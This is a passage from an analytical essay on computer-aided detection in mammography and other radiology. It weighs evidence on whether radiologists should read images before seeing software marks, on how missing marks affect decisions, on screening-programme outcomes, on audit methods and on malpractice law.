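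The "unaided" row has the same weakness as the mammography studies, because those readings were the first half of the second-reader session and the radiologists knew that the marks were coming. Halligan and colleagues (2011), in *Incremental benefit of computer-aided detection*, avoided this problem in CT colonography. Sixteen experienced radiologists looked for polyps in 112 patients three times, at least a month apart: without software, with second-reader use and with concurrent use, in random order. AuntMinnie's *Second-reader CAD improves VC sensitivity* reports that sensitivity improved when the marks came second, and by more than it did with concurrent marks.

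Reading first may help mainly with less important polyps. Taylor, Charman and colleagues (2008), in *CT colonography*, also compared the two orders and found similar sensitivity for polyps of 6 mm or more. Second-reader use did better on smaller ones, which are rarely dangerous. Concurrent use was faster, which Health Imaging reported under the headline *Concurrent CAD utilization speeds CT colonography interpretations*. Breast screening has no comparable size below which a radiologist can safely ignore a cancer, so a loss confined to small lesions would be more serious there.

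Concurrent marks may also help experienced readers less than inexperienced ones. *Assessment of the Incremental Benefit of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)* (Boone, Mallett and colleagues, 2015) compared CT colonography reading with and without concurrent marks. With the marks, experienced readers' sensitivity rose from 57.5% to 62.1% and their specificity fell from 91.0% to 88.3%, but neither change was statistically significant. On a measure that weighs extra detections against extra false alarms, the benefit was 11.2% for inexperienced readers and 3.2% for experienced ones.

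The strongest evidence for concurrent use comes from deep learning applied to tomosynthesis. Twenty-four radiologists read 260 examinations, 65 of them with cancer, with and without a program whose output was available from the start. With the program, their average area under the curve, which is the chance that a reader rates a random cancer case as more suspicious than a random case without cancer, rose from 0.795 to 0.852. Their reading time fell from 64 seconds to 30. AuntMinnieEurope's *Adding CAD to DBT can cut reading time by 14%* describes a smaller reduction in Korea, for both beginners and experienced readers.

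These results undermine the idea that concurrent marks must make radiologists worse. They don't show that concurrent use beats reading first, because the study compared it with using no software. Radiologists who read the 260 examinations unaided and then consulted the same program might have done better still, though it would have taken them more than 30 seconds per examination.

### The cost in time

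Tchou and colleagues (2010) found that reviewing the computer's marks added 19% to radiologists' mean reading time for digital screening mammograms. In Britain, Khoo and colleagues (2005) measured 25 seconds per case without the software and 45 seconds with it. The review took about 20 seconds per case in both studies, or between five and six hours per 1,000 cases, but the percentage increase was much larger in Britain because the readers there were much faster to begin with.

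That was the cost of having marks at all, compared with having none. Where the alternative is concurrent use, the read-first rule costs more. At the tomosynthesis speeds above, a full unaided reading takes 34 seconds longer than a concurrent one, and a 20-second review brings the difference to 54 seconds. (The review may be shorter with newer software, which places fewer false marks.)

The time needed to prevent each loss can be roughly estimated. Suppose that concurrent readers would lose a fifth of the unmarked cancers, as Taplin's radiologists did, and that reading first would prevent all of those losses. In Morton and colleagues' study, that would have prevented the loss of about 5 of the 27 unmarked cancers, or one in every 4,000 mammograms. At 54 seconds per mammogram, the rule would take about 60 hours of radiologists' time per loss prevented. With software that left half as many cancers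 unmarked, it would take about 120 hours.

In sixty hours, a radiologist could also read some 3,400 more tomosynthesis examinations unaided and, at American detection rates, find nearly 20 cancers. A clinic with a long waiting list could therefore do more good by reading faster, and the minute is easier to justify where there is no such list. The estimate assumes that the rule works perfectly, which favors the rule, but it leaves out any additional marked cancers that a proper first search would find.

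The interactive display mentioned earlier, which shows no marks until the reader asks about a spot, is a faster compromise. In one test, readers' mean sensitivity for masses rose from 25.1% to 34.8% with such a display, while the time per case barely changed, from 84.7 to 85.9 seconds. But the display can't correct search errors, because readers don't ask about spots they haven't looked at. And if a reader asks about a cancer that the software has missed, the response is closer to an explicit "no" than to a missing mark.

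### Less reliance, or just more stubbornness

If committing to an opinion first makes people rely on software more sensibly, they should reject more of its wrong advice while still accepting its right advice. If it only anchors them to their opinion, they should reject more of both.

Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists, who used an AI program to help identify abnormalities on animals' X-rays. The radiologists either saw the program's findings from the start or had to register a provisional answer first. Those who answered first agreed with the program less often, whether it was right or wrong, so seeing the findings from the start had an anchoring effect. Those who answered first also found the advice less useful and were less inclined to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Registering an answer did not lengthen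 the task, unlike the extra reading in the lung and mammography studies.

Some anchoring is welcome under the unmarked-finding rule, though. A radiologist who has recorded a suspicion and sticks to it when no mark appears is following the ImageChecker manual. Anchoring becomes a problem when she has recorded "normal" and sticks to that despite a correct mark. A good procedure would therefore make a recorded suspicion hard to withdraw and a recorded "normal" easy to revise. Second Look's label came close to this, since it allowed marks only to add work-ups.

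The order seems to matter less when the advice is very good. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 clinicians written diagnostic cases and a custom chatbot. The clinicians scored 85% when the chatbot gave its opinion first, 82% when they gave theirs first, and 75% with conventional resources only. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant. The chatbot scored 90% on its own, so it gave little wrong advice that forming an opinion first could have protected clinicians from. It also wrote a commentary on where its opinion differed from the clinician's, which provided far more information than a radiologist gets from a missing mark.

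Some reporting systems now do the opposite of reading first and fill in the report before the radiologist has looked at the image. Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, tested this with eight residents and medical students, who each read 35 bedside chest X-rays in three ways. Agreement with a panel of experts, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.58 when they wrote free text, 0.60 when they filled in an empty template, and 0.71 when the AI had filled in the template for them. The time per X-ray fell from 88 seconds to 37 and then to 25. Most of that reduction came from the template rather than the AI, and the further reduction with AI was not statistically significant for the more experienced readers.

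The program scored 0.81 on its own, so the readers were not simply accepting what it had filled in, though on average they would have scored higher if they had. But a pre-filled template puts "none" beside every abnormality the program has missed, much like the explicit negative messages that did badly in Patterson and Kunar's experiments. An average score doesn't show how often the readers corrected a wrong "none", which is the figure that matters for unmarked findings. Khoobi and colleagues also did not vary when the AI's answer appeared, so their result can't show whether reading first would have helped.

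### Does reading first preserve skill?

Another argument for the rule concerns long-term skill. Radiologists who always read with the marks on may slowly lose the ability to find cancers unaided, and trainees who start that way may never acquire it. Reading first provides practice on every case, and turning on the marks afterwards gives immediate, if imperfect, feedback.

The evidence that people lose skill in this way comes mostly from outside radiology. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to draw boxes around possible polyps on live colonoscopy video. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a polyp that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in the 648 colonoscopies they did without it.

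A fall of 6 points in three months is large, and lost skill may not explain all of it. The researchers compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without the AI, so the patients may have differed. The centres were also busier, with 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period. The result that deskilling explains least well is that the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of the colonoscopies they did with the AI, still below their unaided rate before it arrived. AI usually raises detection, so something else, such as heavier workloads or lower-risk patients, may have lowered the rate both with and without it.

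Even if deskilling caused the whole fall, the study only weakly supports the read-first rule. After the AI was introduced, the doctors still did almost half of their colonoscopies without it, and that practice did not prevent the drop. Unaided practice on every case might work better than practice on about half of them, especially if the software's answer follows immediately. But a radiologist who knows that the answer will follow isn't practising quite the same task as one who is reading alone. A proper test would randomly assign radiologists to read first or to use concurrent marks for about a year, and then have both groups read the same cases without software.

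## Cancers found and missed in screening programmes

Until somebody runs that experiment, screening records are the closest substitute. Clinics have used detection software on millions of women, and cancer registries show how many cancers radiologists found and how many were diagnosed after a negative screen. If breaking the two rules does serious harm, some of it should appear in these figures.

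### American clinics from 1998 to 2009

Joshua Fenton and his colleagues (2007) studied 43 American clinics from 1998 to 2002, covering 429,345 mammograms and 2,351 women diagnosed with cancer within a year of screening. Seven of the clinics began using ImageChecker during the study. Its label told radiologists to read each mammogram before looking at the software's marks. After the clinics adopted it, their recall rate rose from 10.1% to 13.2% and their biopsy rate rose by a fifth, but the number of cancers they found per 1,000 women stayed almost the same.

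Recalls increased, whereas we would expect them to fall if radiologists were dismissing unmarked findings. The increase fits better with radiologists following the labels, since marks that come after a full reading can only add recalls. But it was about three times as large as in the sequential studies by Freer and Ulissey and by Morton and colleagues, where the marks added about 1 recall per 100 women. Sensitivity also rose, from 80.4% to 84.0%, though the women screened after the change had only 156 cancers, too few to rule out chance. The researchers estimated that a study would need about 750,000 mammograms to measure the effect on sensitivity reliably.

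The American College of Radiology objected to the study six weeks after it appeared. It noted that accuracy had fallen because of extra false positives, not because radiologists found fewer cancers, and that the design could not show how many cancers they would have missed without the software (ACR, 2007). Both points are fair, but for the same reason the design also could not show how many cancers radiologists missed because of the software.

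The College also pointed to a statistically significant increase in ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that are still confined to the milk ducts and may never become dangerous. DCIS rose from 28% to 37% of all cancers, which was just significant, but the increase in DCIS per 1,000 women was not significant, and invasive cancers found at screening became slightly rarer. Finally, the College argued that CADe may well be worthwhile "when properly used", to supplement careful reading. Fenton's team had not checked whether the radiologists at the seven clinics used it that way.

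Fenton, Abraham and colleagues (2011) studied the question again with more data in *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice*. The study covered more than 1.6 million film mammograms from 684,956 women at 90 clinics, according to MDedge's *CAD software does not improve mammogram accuracy*. Yee (2011), in *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows*, reports that radiologists again had lower specificity and a lower positive predictive value with the software, and about the same sensitivity for invasive cancer. The software also made no difference to the size or stage of invasive tumours, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*. Fenton and colleagues limited their conclusion to CADe "as currently implemented in clinical practice", which leaves open whether radiologists with better habits would get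 better results.

Both studies used film, whereas Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, examined 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. About four-fifths of these were read with computer-aided detection. Of the 271 radiologists, 107 read some mammograms with it and some without.

| Comparison (without software → with) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers found per 1,000 screens |
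|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton's seven clinics, before and after | 80.4% → 84.0% | 90.2% → 87.2% | 4.2 → 4.2 |
| All radiologists (Lehman and colleagues) | 87.3% → 85.3% | 91.4% → 91.6% | 4.1 → 4.1 |
| The 107 who read both ways (Lehman and colleagues) | 89.6% → 83.3% | 89.6% → 90.7% | not given |

The differences in the middle row could all be due to chance, and so could the slightly higher rate of interval cancers with the software (0.76 per 1,000 screens, against 0.62 without it). Levman's argument that software which finds cancers earlier hardly raises measured sensitivity might explain why these results show so little difference, but it can't explain the 6.3-point fall in sensitivity among radiologists who read both with and without the software.

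### Why the same radiologists did worse

Lehman and colleagues suggest that missing marks may be responsible for the 6.3-point fall in sensitivity, and cite Taplin's experiment. But the fall is too large for his figures to explain. In his experiment, sensitivity fell by 7.3 points on unmarked cancers and rose by 0.4 on marked ones. With those changes, software that leaves 40% of cancers unmarked would lower overall sensitivity by 2.7 points, and software that leaves 12% unmarked would lower it by half a point. For missing marks alone to cause the whole fall, radiologists would have to lose about 16 points on unmarked cancers if the software left 40% unmarked, and about 55 if it left 12% unmarked.

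Radiologists in ordinary practice may have relied on the software far more than those in Taplin's study did. They may have searched less thoroughly, which could have led them to miss some marked cancers too if they then dismissed the marks. Or many of them may have opened the marks straight away, in which case the result is better evidence about the effects of breaking the read-first rule than of following it.

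Chance and differences between clinics are at least equally plausible explanations. The 107 radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without the software. If cancer was as common among those women as in the whole study, there were about 230 cancers, of which the radiologists missed about 24. At their sensitivity with the software, they would have missed about 39, so the result depends on a difference of about 15 cancers. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.29 to 0.97, just short of 1, which would mean no effect. Half of the radiologists used the software for at least 93% of their mammograms, so a minority must have supplied most of the readings without it.

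The radiologists also read different mammograms with the software than without it. They used it at some clinics and not at others, and clinics may have used it on harder cases. Lehman and colleagues adjusted for the women's age, race and time since their last mammogram, but say that a subgroup result like this needs caution.

If the drop in sensitivity with the software was real, the gain in specificity did little to offset it. In the raw figures, specificity was 1.1 points higher with the software, so about 34 healthy women were spared a recall for each cancer missed. That ratio is close to the one in the Swedish and German data and might justify the lower sensitivity, but most of the gain disappears after adjustment, when the odds ratio for specificity is only 1.02.

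### Two practices that were happier with the software

Diagnostic Imaging's *Breast screening trial favors computer-aided detection* describes a practice in North Carolina that switched from two readers to one reader with CADe. Matthew Gromet, its head of breast imaging, compared 112,413 mammograms from before the switch with 118,808 from after it. Sensitivity was 81.4% for the first of the two readers, 88% for the pair, and 90.4% for the single reader with CADe. The single reader with CADe recalled 10.6% of women, and the pair recalled 11.9%.

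The detection rates are much weaker evidence against Fenton than the sensitivity figures appear to be. The single reader with the software found 4.20 cancers per 1,000 women, against 4.12 for the first reader alone and 4.46 for the pair. Dividing each detection rate by its sensitivity gives a total of about 5.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the double-reading years and 4.6 in the software years. So sensitivity rose mainly because the clinic knew of fewer missed cancers in the later period. If the total had been 5.1 per 1,000 in both periods, sensitivity with the software would have been 83%.

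The first reader may also be a poor substitute for a radiologist working alone, because a reader who knows that a colleague will check the same mammogram has the same reason to be less careful as one who knows that computer-aided detection will check it.

The San Francisco practice mentioned earlier, which Jessica Leung described, is more informative about the rules because its record-keeping relied on a set reading order. According to AuntMinnie, its nine radiologists had to decide whether to recall a patient before they opened the marks, then record in a database whether each recall came from the radiologist, the software or both. The recall rate rose from 5.8% to 6.5%, and six of the nine cancers credited to the software were DCIS.

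The practice diagnosed the 34 unmarked cancers, 10% of the total, because radiologists recalled the women anyway, as the unmarked-finding rule requires. The database did not record suspicions that radiologists dropped after seeing the marks, so nobody can say how often they failed to follow the rule.

### Did radiologists read first?

None of the large American studies recorded whether radiologists looked first at the mammogram or at the software's marks. Fenton's team asked clinics whether they used the software and on what share of mammograms, and Lehman's team knew whether it had been used for each mammogram. The studies therefore counted radiologists who opened the marks immediately as users, along with those who followed the label and read the mammogram first.

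In *Actual versus intended use of CAD systems in the clinical environment*, Zheng, Chough and colleagues (2006) pointed out that everyone assumed radiologists were using CADe as a second reader, but it was not clear whether they did so in a busy clinic. They directly observed ten experienced radiologists during the clinical reading of 635 mammography examinations. However, we cannot infer from ten radiologists' habits what the 271 radiologists in Lehman and colleagues' study did, and people may follow a procedure more closely when observed.

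Researchers have shown little interest in the question since. Masud, Al-Rei and Lokker (2019), in *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*, noted that many studies had examined the software's accuracy but that its implementation in clinics had been "largely overlooked". Some radiologists may have followed the rules because they thought they had to. Nover and colleagues wrongly describe both rules as FDA requirements on radiologists.

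Data on reading habits are lacking, but a British trial called CADET II partly shows whether the cancers that radiologists missed had marks. It compared one reader using CADe with two readers without it. AuntMinnie's *Why are correct CAD marks ignored* reports that the single readers recalled 160 of 201 women with cancer and dismissed a correct mark in 16 of the other 41. That leaves 25 missed cancers with no correct mark. The same reader might have missed some of those 25 without the software too, so 25 is an upper limit on the number missed because a mark was absent.

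Watanabe, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence*, approached the problem from the other end. At a clinic in southern California where radiologists used ImageChecker, 317 women with cancer had earlier mammograms on file. Two radiologists who knew where each cancer had appeared judged that 90 of the women should have had a recall on an earlier mammogram. Hindsight makes such judgements too harsh, but seven other radiologists, reading those mammograms without marks and without knowing the outcome, caught 51% of the 90 cancers on average. So many of them were catchable. The researchers did not report which of the 90 ImageChecker had marked, which is what one would need to know to blame either missing marks or dismissed ones. (CureMetrix, which sells a competing program, paid for the study.)

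### A Swedish trial without an unaided first reading

The evidence for deep-learning software is much better, because a randomised trial counted interval cancers. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the results after two years of follow-up.

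A version of Transpara scored every mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10 before it was assigned to readers. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. Lund University says the program also marked suspicious findings on the mammograms to support the radiologists. Neither account describes an unaided first reading.

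Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, and did 44% less reading, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 in the control group.

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the last result as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. The trial does not establish that. Its confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, which was enough to show that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than the 20% the researchers had set as their limit. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer larger ones (38 against 48), but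 the researchers offer these counts only as a description.

The rates imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, and that about 82 and 93 women, respectively, had interval cancers. The AI group therefore had about 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would apparently not have surfaced within two years. Finding them early may still be valuable, but the gain in detection doesn't prove that radiologists found as many of the cancers with low scores as they would have without AI.

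*Performance across different versions* tested MASAI's version of the program on another set of women, and 12.9% of the cancers found at screening and 55% of the interval cancers scored 9 or less. If the 12.9% share applied to MASAI's control group, about 34 of its 262 screen-detected cancers would have scored that low. In the AI group, cancers like these would have had one reader instead of two.

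If the low score also made that reader miss a fifth of them, roughly the loss that Taplin measured, about seven more cancers would be missed among 53,000 women. MASAI was too small to detect such a loss, which would require a trial with well over a million women in each group. MASAI's results therefore make a large harm from absent marks unlikely in a programme run this way, but they can't rule out a harm of the size the reading experiments suggest.

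### A German programme that hides the marks and shows the all-clear

The German PRAIM study applied the read-first rule to only one of the software's two kinds of output, its alerts. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. The program, Vara MG, sorted mammograms into three groups. It tagged the least suspicious 57% as "normal", and radiologists could see the tag in their case list before they opened the images. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it prepared an alert with the suspicious spots outlined, which Vara calls a safety net. The rest had neither a tag nor an alert.

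The alert appeared only after a radiologist had read one of those mammograms and called it unsuspicious, and she then had to accept or reject the alert. She could not open the outlines earlier, so this design enforces the read-first rule more strictly than any label could. A radiologist who has already found something suspicious also never sees whether the program marked it, so a missing outline can't lead her to dismiss the finding.

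In Eisemann and colleagues' study, radiologists in the AI group found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women after statistical adjustment, compared with 5.7 in the control group, and had a slightly lower recall rate. They accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, and these were followed by 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. More than a third of those recalls found cancer, compared with 4% of the extra recalls prompted by older software in Morton and colleagues' study. Eisemann and colleagues say that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, which is probably a little too strong, since a second radiologist also read each mammogram and might have caught some.

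The adjustment matters because the radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer. Many of them read the "normal" cases in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first could not enlarge all four views at once. The researchers had not foreseen this and had to change their analysis. Radiologists may not follow the workflow a designer intended. Some of the researchers work for Vara.

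The cases tagged "normal" are the relevant ones for a missing mark. The program also tagged mammograms in the control group, but the radiologists there did not use the viewer that displayed the tag, although some had probably seen it in the list before switching viewers. The percentages and rates in this table are calculated from Eisemann and colleagues' counts.

| Mammograms tagged "normal" | AI group | Control group |
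|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Recalled | 1,905 (1.2%) | 1,162 (1.1%) |
| Biopsies | 82 | 86 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 tagged mammograms | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers in these mammograms, but would have found 36 at the control group's rate. This is roughly what one would expect if the tag made radiologists less likely to find a cancer or to pursue a suspicion.

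The recall rates don't fit that explanation very well, since the AI group recalled slightly more of the tagged women. The drop came after recall, when about 4% of the recalled women in the AI group had a biopsy, against 7% in the control group. Doctors who knew about the tag may have been more easily reassured during the work-up, or the AI group's recalls may have been for weaker findings. Selection could also explain part of the difference, if radiologists who saw something worrying on a "normal" mammogram switched to the viewer with better zoom and so moved that case to the control group. With 45 cancers in total, the difference is also at the edge of what chance would produce.

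Even if the tag caused the whole difference, it led radiologists to miss 16 cancers, while the alerts led them to find 204. About a third of the 204 were DCIS or of uncertain type, but the balance still strongly favours the software. Recalls of tagged cases also found few cancers. In the AI group, radiologists recalled 94 healthy women for every cancer they found this way, about three times the Swedish and German ratios for findings that the software had not flagged. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged mammograms, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and the recall rate 15% lower.

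Those figures are the best argument so far for letting software cancel some recalls. But they apply to an explicit "normal" tag with a very cautious threshold, not to the absence of a mark. In PRAIM, the program gave no alert for 98.5% of mammograms but tagged only 57% as normal, so most cancers without an alert may well have been among the mammograms that received neither an alert nor a normal tag. The 20 cancers also include only those that radiologists caught. Women whose cancers nobody saw received a negative result, and the researchers expect to need two to three years of follow-up to count them.

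Radiologists also spent less time on the tagged mammograms, a median of 16 seconds compared with 30 for those without a tag or alert. Normal mammograms are quicker to read anyway, and the researchers could not measure reading times in the control group, so they could not tell how much of the difference came from trusting the tag.

### What carries over to American screening

MASAI counts against the claim that a read-first rule is necessary. Its radiologists used marks as support without a separate unaided reading, and they found more cancers than two unaided radiologists did, with no sign of more interval cancers. PRAIM shows that good results are also possible under a strict version of the rule. Neither study compared reading orders, so MASAI's radiologists might have done better if they had read first, or might only have worked more slowly.

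European screening provides some protection that American clinics lack. Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues note in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* (2012) that European guidelines call for two radiologists to read each mammogram independently. In 59% of PRAIM's AI group, only one of the two used the AI viewer. If the "normal" tag misled that radiologist, the other could still send the case to a consensus meeting. An American radiologist usually has no second reader, so if she dismisses a suspicious finding, it won't be reviewed until the woman's next screen.

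This objection is weaker against MASAI. A 44% cut in readings implies that a single radiologist read nearly nine out of ten mammograms in the AI group. These had the lower scores, where a missing mark could do the most damage. In that respect the trial resembles American practice more than European. However, its screening programme recalls about 2% of women, according to *Augmentation or erosion*, and American radiologists recall four or five times as many. Their extra recalls are mostly for weaker findings, on which a low score could have more influence, for better or worse.

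A programme's results also depend on the version and settings of its software. In *Performance across different versions*, an update raised the share of screen-detected cancers given the top score from 87.1% to 93.5%, roughly halving the share that scored lower. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes Google's program in the British health service. The program performed well on 115,973 old mammograms. Researchers then ran it on new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, and found that its threshold needed resetting because the new cases differed from the old ones. A clinic that buys the same product later, or uses different X-ray machines, can't assume that an unmarked finding carries the same risk of cancer as it did in the trial.

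These studies also don't show what radiologists did with their own suspicions. In ScreenTrustCAD and in Lehnen and colleagues' German study, the two readers never saw the software's output, so it could not have changed their first opinions. MASAI's published results count cancers and recalls. PRAIM came closest, because its viewer recorded each alert that a radiologist saw and whether she accepted it, but it did not record when a radiologist noticed a density on a mammogram tagged "normal", considered a recall, and decided against it.

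## How the rules could be enforced

It is hard to call an instruction a requirement if radiologists can ignore it without anybody noticing. The read-first rule is easier to check because it concerns the order of events on a screen, which a computer can control and record. The unmarked-finding rule concerns a radiologist's reason for a decision, which a clinic can only infer by comparing what she thought before she saw the marks with what she did afterwards. A court can try to do the same if the patient later sues.

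### Locks and logs

Mammography workstations already control when marks appear. Intelerad's *Displaying CAD Marks on Mammography Images* explains that the company's viewer can show the marks automatically at a set step of the reading, but the radiologist can override this setting by pressing the asterisk key. This default helps radiologists who intend to read the images before seeing the marks, but it doesn't stop a radiologist in a hurry from displaying them early.

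A lock would hide the marks until the radiologist had stored a first assessment that she could not overwrite, but she could still store "normal" after a glance.

A log of when she opened the images, stored her assessment and opened the marks is less intrusive, and it would show every use of the asterisk key and any very short first readings. But speed alone is poor evidence of carelessness, since radiologists in the German PRAIM study spent a median of only 16 seconds on mammograms tagged "normal". A change over time is better evidence, so if a radiologist's first readings became much shorter after the clinic bought the software, an auditor should ask her why.

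Neither a lock nor a log can detect a suspicion that the radiologist never recorded, and asking her may not reveal it. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who used software that looks for bleeding in the brain. Only four of them (6.2%) agreed that they looked less thoroughly after a negative result. The survey recorded only what they believed about their own reading.

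Clinics could lose fewer suspicions if radiologists could record them more easily. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers reviewed the spots a first reader had annotated and could validate them, dismiss them or add new ones. A workstation could prompt a radiologist to do the same with her own annotations after the computer's marks appear. She could then note a faint density without committing to a recall, and the workstation would keep a record if she later dismissed it.

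A different display could make much of this checking unnecessary. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes software that compares the radiologist's report, once she has dictated it, with the detection program's findings and alerts her only to discrepancies. If the alerts cover only findings that she left out, then, as with PRAIM's alerts, she never learns that the program did not mark a finding she reported. According to the review, too many wrong alerts would undermine trust in such a system.

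### Auditing a withdrawn suspicion

Suppose a radiologist notices an 8 mm density in the left breast, saves "recall, left breast", and then turns on the computer-aided detection marks. The software has not marked the density. A minute later she signs the report as normal.

An auditor needs a record of where the density was, what type of finding the radiologist took it for, and which marks she saw. The record should also include the software's version and operating point, any earlier mammograms she opened before changing her mind, and the reason she gave for changing it. "Unchanged since 2023" is a useful reason because a colleague can check it against the old mammogram. "Looks benign" is much harder to check, and a radiologist who writes "not marked" is admitting that she broke the rule.

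The quickest test is to have a second radiologist read the mammogram, mixed in with other cases, without seeing the computer's marks or knowing that anyone has dropped a suspicion. If this happens within a few days, the clinic can still recall the woman.

Finding out whether the withdrawal caused harm takes much longer. American audits usually count cancers diagnosed within twelve months of a negative screen, but that period is too short here. In Ikeda and colleagues' cases, an average of 14.6 months separated the negative mammogram from the one that showed the cancer. The auditor should count both interval cancers and cancers found at the next screen, because a slow-growing tumour may cause no symptoms before then. Only a cancer in the same place as the density counts against the decision. Some women will have moved to another clinic, so the auditor also needs data from a cancer registry.

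A single practice will see very few cancers among the unmarked suspicions its radiologists withdraw. In a practice that reads 10,000 screening mammograms a year and recalls women at the American tomosynthesis rate, radiologists would initially suspect something in about 830 women, about 57 of whom have cancer. If the software performs as it did in Sweden, it would leave about 450 of the 830 unmarked, including four or five of those with cancer. If the radiologists withdraw one in ten of their unmarked suspicions, the audit would collect 45 cases a year and include a cancer about once every two years.

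A year with no cancers would therefore prove little, because zero out of 45 is compatible with a true rate of about 6%, close to the yield of an ordinary American recall. The practice would need about 150 withdrawals without a cancer, or more than three years' worth, before it could be fairly confident that the rate was below 2%. It would then have to wait for the last of those women to have their next screen, and by then it would probably be using a different version of the software. Practices could get an answer sooner by pooling their records. Thirty practices of this size would collect 1,350 withdrawals a year.

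A practice could audit whether missing marks were changing its radiologists' decisions and have an answer within about a year. Radiologists sometimes change their minds without any software, so the audit needs a comparison. The workstation could ask them to reconsider a random half of their suspicions before it displays the marks, and the rest afterward. If they withdrew 4% of unmarked suspicions while the marks were hidden and 10% once they could see that there was no mark, the missing marks would probably be the cause of the difference. The auditor wouldn't have to wait for any cancers to be diagnosed.

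A clinic can't get the same information by having software check its old reports. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* describes such a check of 25,104 chest X-rays. The software's findings differed from the radiologists' reports in 5,289 cases, and after two rounds of human review the hospitals accepted that 35 of those reports had missed something clinically relevant. This method finds only abnormalities that the software detects and the radiologist missed. If a radiologist noticed a cancer but left it out of her report because the software had not marked it, the report and the software would agree, and the check would not flag the case.

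### What malpractice law requires

Many American radiologists worry more about being sued than about what a device label says. In a survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, over 52% of respondents in the Society of Breast Imaging said that fear of being sued caused them stress. According to AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs*, 71.3% of radiology malpractice claims involve diagnostic errors, and payments averaged $344,197 between 2010 and 2025.

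To win a malpractice suit, a patient generally has to prove that the radiologist fell below the standard of care, meaning what a reasonable radiologist would have done in the circumstances, and that this caused harm. In a missed-cancer case, the patient usually has to show that an earlier diagnosis would have made a difference. Because of this requirement, and because most women with a withdrawn suspicion never have cancer, only a tiny share of the decisions that break the unmarked-finding rule will reach court.

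American courts commonly allow a manufacturer's instructions, including those on a label, as evidence of what a careful doctor would do, usually alongside expert testimony. Departing from them is not automatically negligence, and states differ in how much weight they give it. Professional guidelines have a similar status. The American College of Radiology cites two cases on this in its parameter on AI. A concurring opinion in *Stanley v. McCarver*, an Arizona appeal from 2003, described published guidelines as useful in determining the standard of care. In 2013 the Iowa Supreme Court declined to treat one of the College's technical standards as a national rule about who may perform fluoroscopy, because the College describes its standards as educational.

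R. James Brenner, a radiologist and lawyer who worked on Ikeda and colleagues' study, described the legal test as "not accuracy, but reasonableness" in Diagnostic Imaging's *Ignoring breast CAD findings need not breach standard of care*. He was reassuring radiologists who worried about ignoring a mark on what later proved to be cancer. The mark did not oblige them to recall the woman if they had good reason to think the spot harmless. By the same reasoning, a missing mark does not excuse a radiologist for failing to recall a woman whom a reasonable radiologist would have recalled.

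A radiologist who recorded a suspicion and then dropped it is in an especially weak position if she is sued. In most missed-cancer cases, the two sides argue over whether the cancer was visible enough for a reasonable radiologist to act on. But her own entry shows that she saw it and thought it justified a recall, so she would have to explain what changed. An earlier mammogram showing the same density is a good answer. If she answers that the software didn't mark it, the patient's lawyer can read out the warning on the software's label, if there is one, and ask how many cancers of this kind the software misses.

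She might reply with figures like the Swedish ones. That reply would be stronger if the label only forbids relying "solely" on the software and she had another reason. But she would need an expert to show that the figures apply to a small density like hers.

### CADe evidence in an Ohio trial

The first known American appeal about CADe evidence concerned a radiologist who had not used the software. Diane Gray had a screening mammogram in June 1998, the month the FDA approved ImageChecker, and Dr David D'Andrea did not call her back for more tests. Doctors diagnosed her with breast cancer in March 2000. She sued, arguing that the 1998 mammogram showed suspicious calcifications that he should have investigated.

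Ridley reports in *CAD results as evidence in Ohio trial may open door* that before the trial, a defence expert, Michael Ulissey, ran the 1998 films through a CADe program, which placed no marks on either breast. Ulissey, who co-wrote the Texas screening study with Freer, testified that if the program does not mark a calcium deposit, there is "greater than a 99% chance" that the film contains no malignant calcium. The jury found for the defence.

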